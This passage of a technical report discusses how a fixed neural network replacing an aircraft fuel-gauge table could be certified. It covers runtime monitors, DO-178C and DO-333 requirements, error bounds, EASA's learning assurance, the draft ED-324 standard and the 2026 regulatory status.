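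An independent measurement gives the broadest protection because it doesn't rely on the same sensors or model. For fuel, the software can subtract what the engines have burned from the amount loaded before departure. If the flow meters are accurate to 1 per cent and the engines have burned half a tank, this estimate is off by up to 0.5 points, plus any error in the starting amount. A difference of more than 1.5 points would therefore suggest a leak or a fault in one of the measurements. Durand and colleagues describe similar checks for their runway detector. A monitor checks whether the runway's corners fit together geometrically and whether the estimated position has jumped, and other software compares the position with radio landing guidance and satellite and inertial navigation.

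Every monitor also raises some false alarms. On the fuel gauge that Sidrane and colleagues verified, a monitor that flagged every reading outside their 3σ noise limits would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. Waiting for three such readings in a row would reduce this to about once an hour, if the noise in each reading is independent. But the monitor would then miss any fault that lasts fewer than three readings. On Qantas flight 72, data spikes got past a safeguard that relied on timing.

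## What aviation rules and draft standards ask for

A manufacturer that wants to fly a fixed network has to convince an aviation authority (EASA in Europe, the FAA in the United States) that the network is safe. Both authorities accept DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, as a way to show that a program is fit for use. The standard dates from 2011 and assumes that people design a program step by step and can explain each part of it.

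### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor ones, and E is for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, D has 26 and E has none. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, a possible catastrophic failure requires level A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C in many small ones.

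For a fuel gauge that uses a table, the work at the upper levels would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers write high-level requirements, such as "the displayed quantity shall be within one percentage point of the true quantity at every pitch angle from −10 to 10 degrees".
2. They break these down into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code, such as how to find the surrounding cell and weight its corner entries.
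3. They write the code and trace it in both directions. Every requirement must lead to some code, and all the code must lead back to a requirement.
4. They derive tests from the requirements, for normal inputs and for abnormal ones such as a missing signal.
5. They measure how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

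Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of software certification in aviation.

### Where a trained network does not fit

The code that runs a fixed network can go through all five steps, because it only has to multiply, add and apply an activation function correctly. The weights are the difficult part. An engineer can trace a table entry, such as 412 kilograms for a certain attitude and fuel height, to the tank model and recalculate it. But a weight of 3.7 between the roll angle and the twelfth neuron corresponds to no requirement, and is right or wrong only in combination with all the other weights.

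SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a set of slides about a draft standard for machine learning. According to the slides, one of the main gaps in the current approach is that training produces a detailed design that is "not directly traceable to functional needs" and that people can't directly understand.

DO-178C covers stored numbers that control what a program does, which it calls parameter data items. A look-up table is a natural example. Engineers may verify such data separately from the code only under certain conditions, including that they can verify all the behaviour that results from the data. They can do this for a table by checking the entries and relying on the known behaviour of interpolation. Testing a network at a finite number of inputs doesn't seem enough, since the hidden spike between test points is also behaviour that results from the data. An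 error bound over the whole input domain would be much better evidence, but there seems to be no published case that settles whether an authority would accept weights as parameter data on that basis.

### Analysis in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program. The method must be sound, meaning that it never confirms something false. Applicants must also state each property in an unambiguous notation and justify every assumption behind the proof.

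An error bound suits this well. The requirement for the network might be

|f(x) − φ(x)| ≤ 0.3 for every x in the input domain.

A test checks this for one x, while the grid method or a verification tool can check it for every x. The LipSDP variant that gave a Lipschitz constant below the true one would not qualify, even if its results on other networks were good.

A proof doesn't run the program, so there is no code coverage to measure. Instead, DO-333 requires the applicant to show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that no output depends on an input it shouldn't, and that the program contains no code without a purpose. For a network, the most important of these checks is whether the set of requirements is complete. The ripple of 0.02 points easily meets the error requirement above, but it could disrupt software that calculates how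 fast the reading is changing. If the aircraft has such software, the requirements are incomplete until they also limit the slope of the error.

A proof about the network's formula or source code does not automatically hold for the compiled program. The applicant has to analyse the compiled program or show that compiling preserved the proven property. Either way, some tests on the aircraft's own computer remain compulsory. This seems wise, because Szász and colleagues designed networks to behave differently on different computers.

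If the verification tool's results replace other checks, the applicant also has to "qualify" the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that use. The requirements are lighter than for a tool that writes flight code, because a faulty verification tool can miss an error but can't insert one. Zakrzewski's grid method should be easier to qualify than a large tool such as α,β-CROWN, since two engineers could much more easily program its arithmetic independently and compare the results.

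### Learning assurance

EASA has taken a different route from DO-178C, partly through two projects from 2019 to 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for pilots. The first project looked at a network that guides an aircraft to a runway, and the second looked at one that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process, called learning assurance.

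Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding a stage for data and training in the middle:

1. Set the requirements for the system and for its data.
2. Collect the data and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the candidate networks, the training method and the measures of success.
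4. Train the candidates and use the validation set to pick the best.
5. Evaluate that network on the test set.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify the converted network.
8. Check independently that the engineers used the data correctly and that it matches the requirements.
9. Verify the requirements for the whole system.

A fuel gauge could go through the same process. Its training data would come from the tank model, so checking the data would largely mean checking that model. An error bound would belong in step 7, because the installed weights and arithmetic are not final until then. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that the performance guarantees from training still hold on the aircraft.

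### Generalization

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions the authorities could ask applicants. One is how the applicant has verified that a model performs well enough and meets "generalisation and robustness properties". EASA's study with Collins Aerospace also looked at stability. Each of these properties corresponds to a bounding method, though not always exactly.

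Generalization means that a network performs well on inputs it was not trained on. This sounds like a bound between test points, but the usual guarantee is statistical and concerns an average. Suppose N random tests give an average error of size ē, and no error can be larger than B. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average error is then at most

ē + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

For the network with the hidden spike, the crude limit gives B = 20 percentage points. With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.30 points. The spike is so narrow that it raises the average error over the whole domain by only 0.02 points, so the tests would typically show that the average error is below about 0.32 points. The network would therefore pass a requirement that the average error be at most 0.5 points. About 25 of the tests would land in the bad stretch, but they would not count as failures under a requirement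 on the average.

Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the statistical guarantee unless the engineers control this carefully. If they try 20 networks on the same 10,000 tests and keep the best, ln(1/δ) has to become ln(20/δ), and the second term rises from 0.30 to 0.39 points. An error bound is a proof about one particular network, so the number of networks the engineers rejected doesn't affect it.

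The guarantee also assumes that inputs in flight follow the same distribution as those in the tests. Cima and colleagues call ensuring this an essential prerequisite, and discuss monitors that detect inputs unlike the expected ones. An error bound applies to any inputs inside the domain, whatever their distribution, but it requires a reference function.

### Stability and robustness

Airbus checked stability around individual test points, meaning that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. A Lipschitz constant bounds this change in output over the whole domain, and a verification tool can bound it for one region at a time.

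The required limit has to allow for changes in the correct reading. In the earlier examples, the correct reading rises by 100 points as x goes from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.005 in x should move it by about 0.5 points. A limit of 0.3 points would reject even a perfect gauge. It therefore makes more sense to require a stable error than a stable reading, at least where there is a reference function.

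*Robustness* has several meanings. Some researchers use it for what this report calls stability, while DO-178C uses it for a program's response to abnormal inputs. Collins Aerospace uses it for good behaviour near the boundary of the operating conditions, which is the most useful meaning for a gauge. EASA's questions also include whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

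With five inputs, 41 per cent of the domain lies near its edge, where at least one input is within 5 per cent of either end of its range (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). An engineer can prove that the network is accurate up to the edge and a little beyond it by adding cells to the grid. If each of the five axes has 20 intervals, adding one at each end increases the number of test points from 4.08 million to 6.44 million. The tank model must also be valid in the added cells.

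| Property | Bounding method | What the engineer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Error bound over the whole domain | A reference function |
| Stability | Lipschitz constant, or a value bound around each input | A limit on how far the output may move |
| Robustness at the edge | Error bound over an enlarged domain, with range checks outside it | A reference that is valid beyond the edge |

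### The draft standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE calls the draft ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The draft standard's first issue would cover only networks that learn from examples with known answers and do not change in service. A fuel gauge with a fixed network qualifies. But the draft covers nothing above level C, so a manufacturer can't use it if the aircraft's safety assessment puts the gauge at level A or B. Adding an independent fuel measurement might lower the gauge's level, because a real backup can count in the safety assessment.

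The draft treats the network and the data processing it needs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". For the gauge, that presumably includes the software that scales and clips the sensor signals. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as performance-based, with safety depending on performance thresholds and accepted errors. The number and rigour of the objectives depend on how serious a failure would be.

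The target date for publishing ED-324 has moved several times. In August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from a ballot at SAE. EUROCAE had just invited more comments in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's annual report gives a target of the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026, the web page for EUROCAE's half of the committee, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The target for a companion document with use cases had moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

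### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposed rules cover systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) and systems that work together with people (Level 2). A network that supplies a fuel reading to a pilot would probably be Level 1.

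These rules are not yet in force. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. According to EUROCAE, the first proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so the standard may become a recognised way to comply with the rules.

EASA has also been developing a concept paper, which gives guidance ahead of formal rules. It published Issue 2 in March 2024 and a *proposed* Issue 3 in June 2026, taking comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and Level 3 systems (which can operate with little or no human involvement). These additions matter little for a small fixed network.

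The FAA's position is less clear. It has published a "Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance", but this is a plan, not a standard that an applicant can comply with. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) cites the roadmap and Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper as signs of growing alignment between regulators and industry. Military Aerospace describes both agencies as still developing guidance for AI.

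### A first test case

Daedalean's traffic detector, which looks for other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot, seems to be the most advanced attempt to certify a neural network for the cockpit. It has a version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, and one for helicopters, Ailumina Vista. AIN reports that both aim for level C and that EASA and the FAA are working on them at the same time. AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025) adds that the company says the agencies are willing to treat the helicopter application as a test case.

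Certification has taken longer than expected. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that certification was likely by early 2025. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. Searches in October 2026 found no report of that certification, although it could have gone unreported.

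The evidence for certification isn't public either. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri in a 2025 interview for the magazine *Vertical* that the company had developed a method with both agencies. Even if the detector is certified, it will be a weak precedent for a fuel gauge. A camera system has no reference function, so its approval would have to rest on data, statistics and monitoring rather than an error bound.

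### A table or a learned system?

Zakrzewski argued in 1999 that a fixed network should be no harder to certify than a table. EUROCAE's web page now lists him as secretary of the group drafting ED-324, but this doesn't show that the draft adopts his argument. The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is not true of a fixed network.

In its slides, the committee comes closer to Zakrzewski's view. There the committee says that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Zakrzewski could also cite EASA, which wrote in 2026 that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A training program is a tool whose output is a list of weights. If an engineer proves that the network with those weights is accurate everywhere in its domain, there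 seems to be little reason to examine the program.

EASA takes the opposite view in the same paper, stating that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Taken literally, this is false of a fixed network, because its readings and error bounds depend only on the finished weights.

EASA's statement makes more sense as a claim about evidence. Cima and colleagues define supervised learning as a way to approximate a function that engineers can't easily implement, using examples of its inputs and outputs. That definition fits a traffic detector well, and poor examples would undermine both its training and its tests. But when a network replaces a fuel table, the function already exists as working software.

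The better argument for learning assurance in a fuel gauge is that an error bound assumes the tank model is correct. The training data come from the same model, so carefully checking their origin might reveal an error in it. That check would be useful even if nobody cared how the training went, because it is a check on φ.

Authorities may also be reluctant to rely on a single argument, because a mistake in the proof or the tool could lead them to approve a bad network. Records of data and training provide some independent reassurance, but good data and careful training can still produce a spike. A second, independently written verification program would probably reduce the risk more.

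Zakrzewski's position seems right for a network that replaces a validated table and has few enough inputs for a complete error bound. The bound could reasonably replace the statistical evidence of generalization, and the data checks could be directed at the tank model. A rule based only on network size would not identify these cases. The fuel gauge that Sidrane and colleagues built stores only about 3,300 numbers, but their proof assumes a fixed acceleration and leaves out the rarest sensor noise. A manufacturer would need other evidence, including some from data, to cover other accelerations and the rarest noise.
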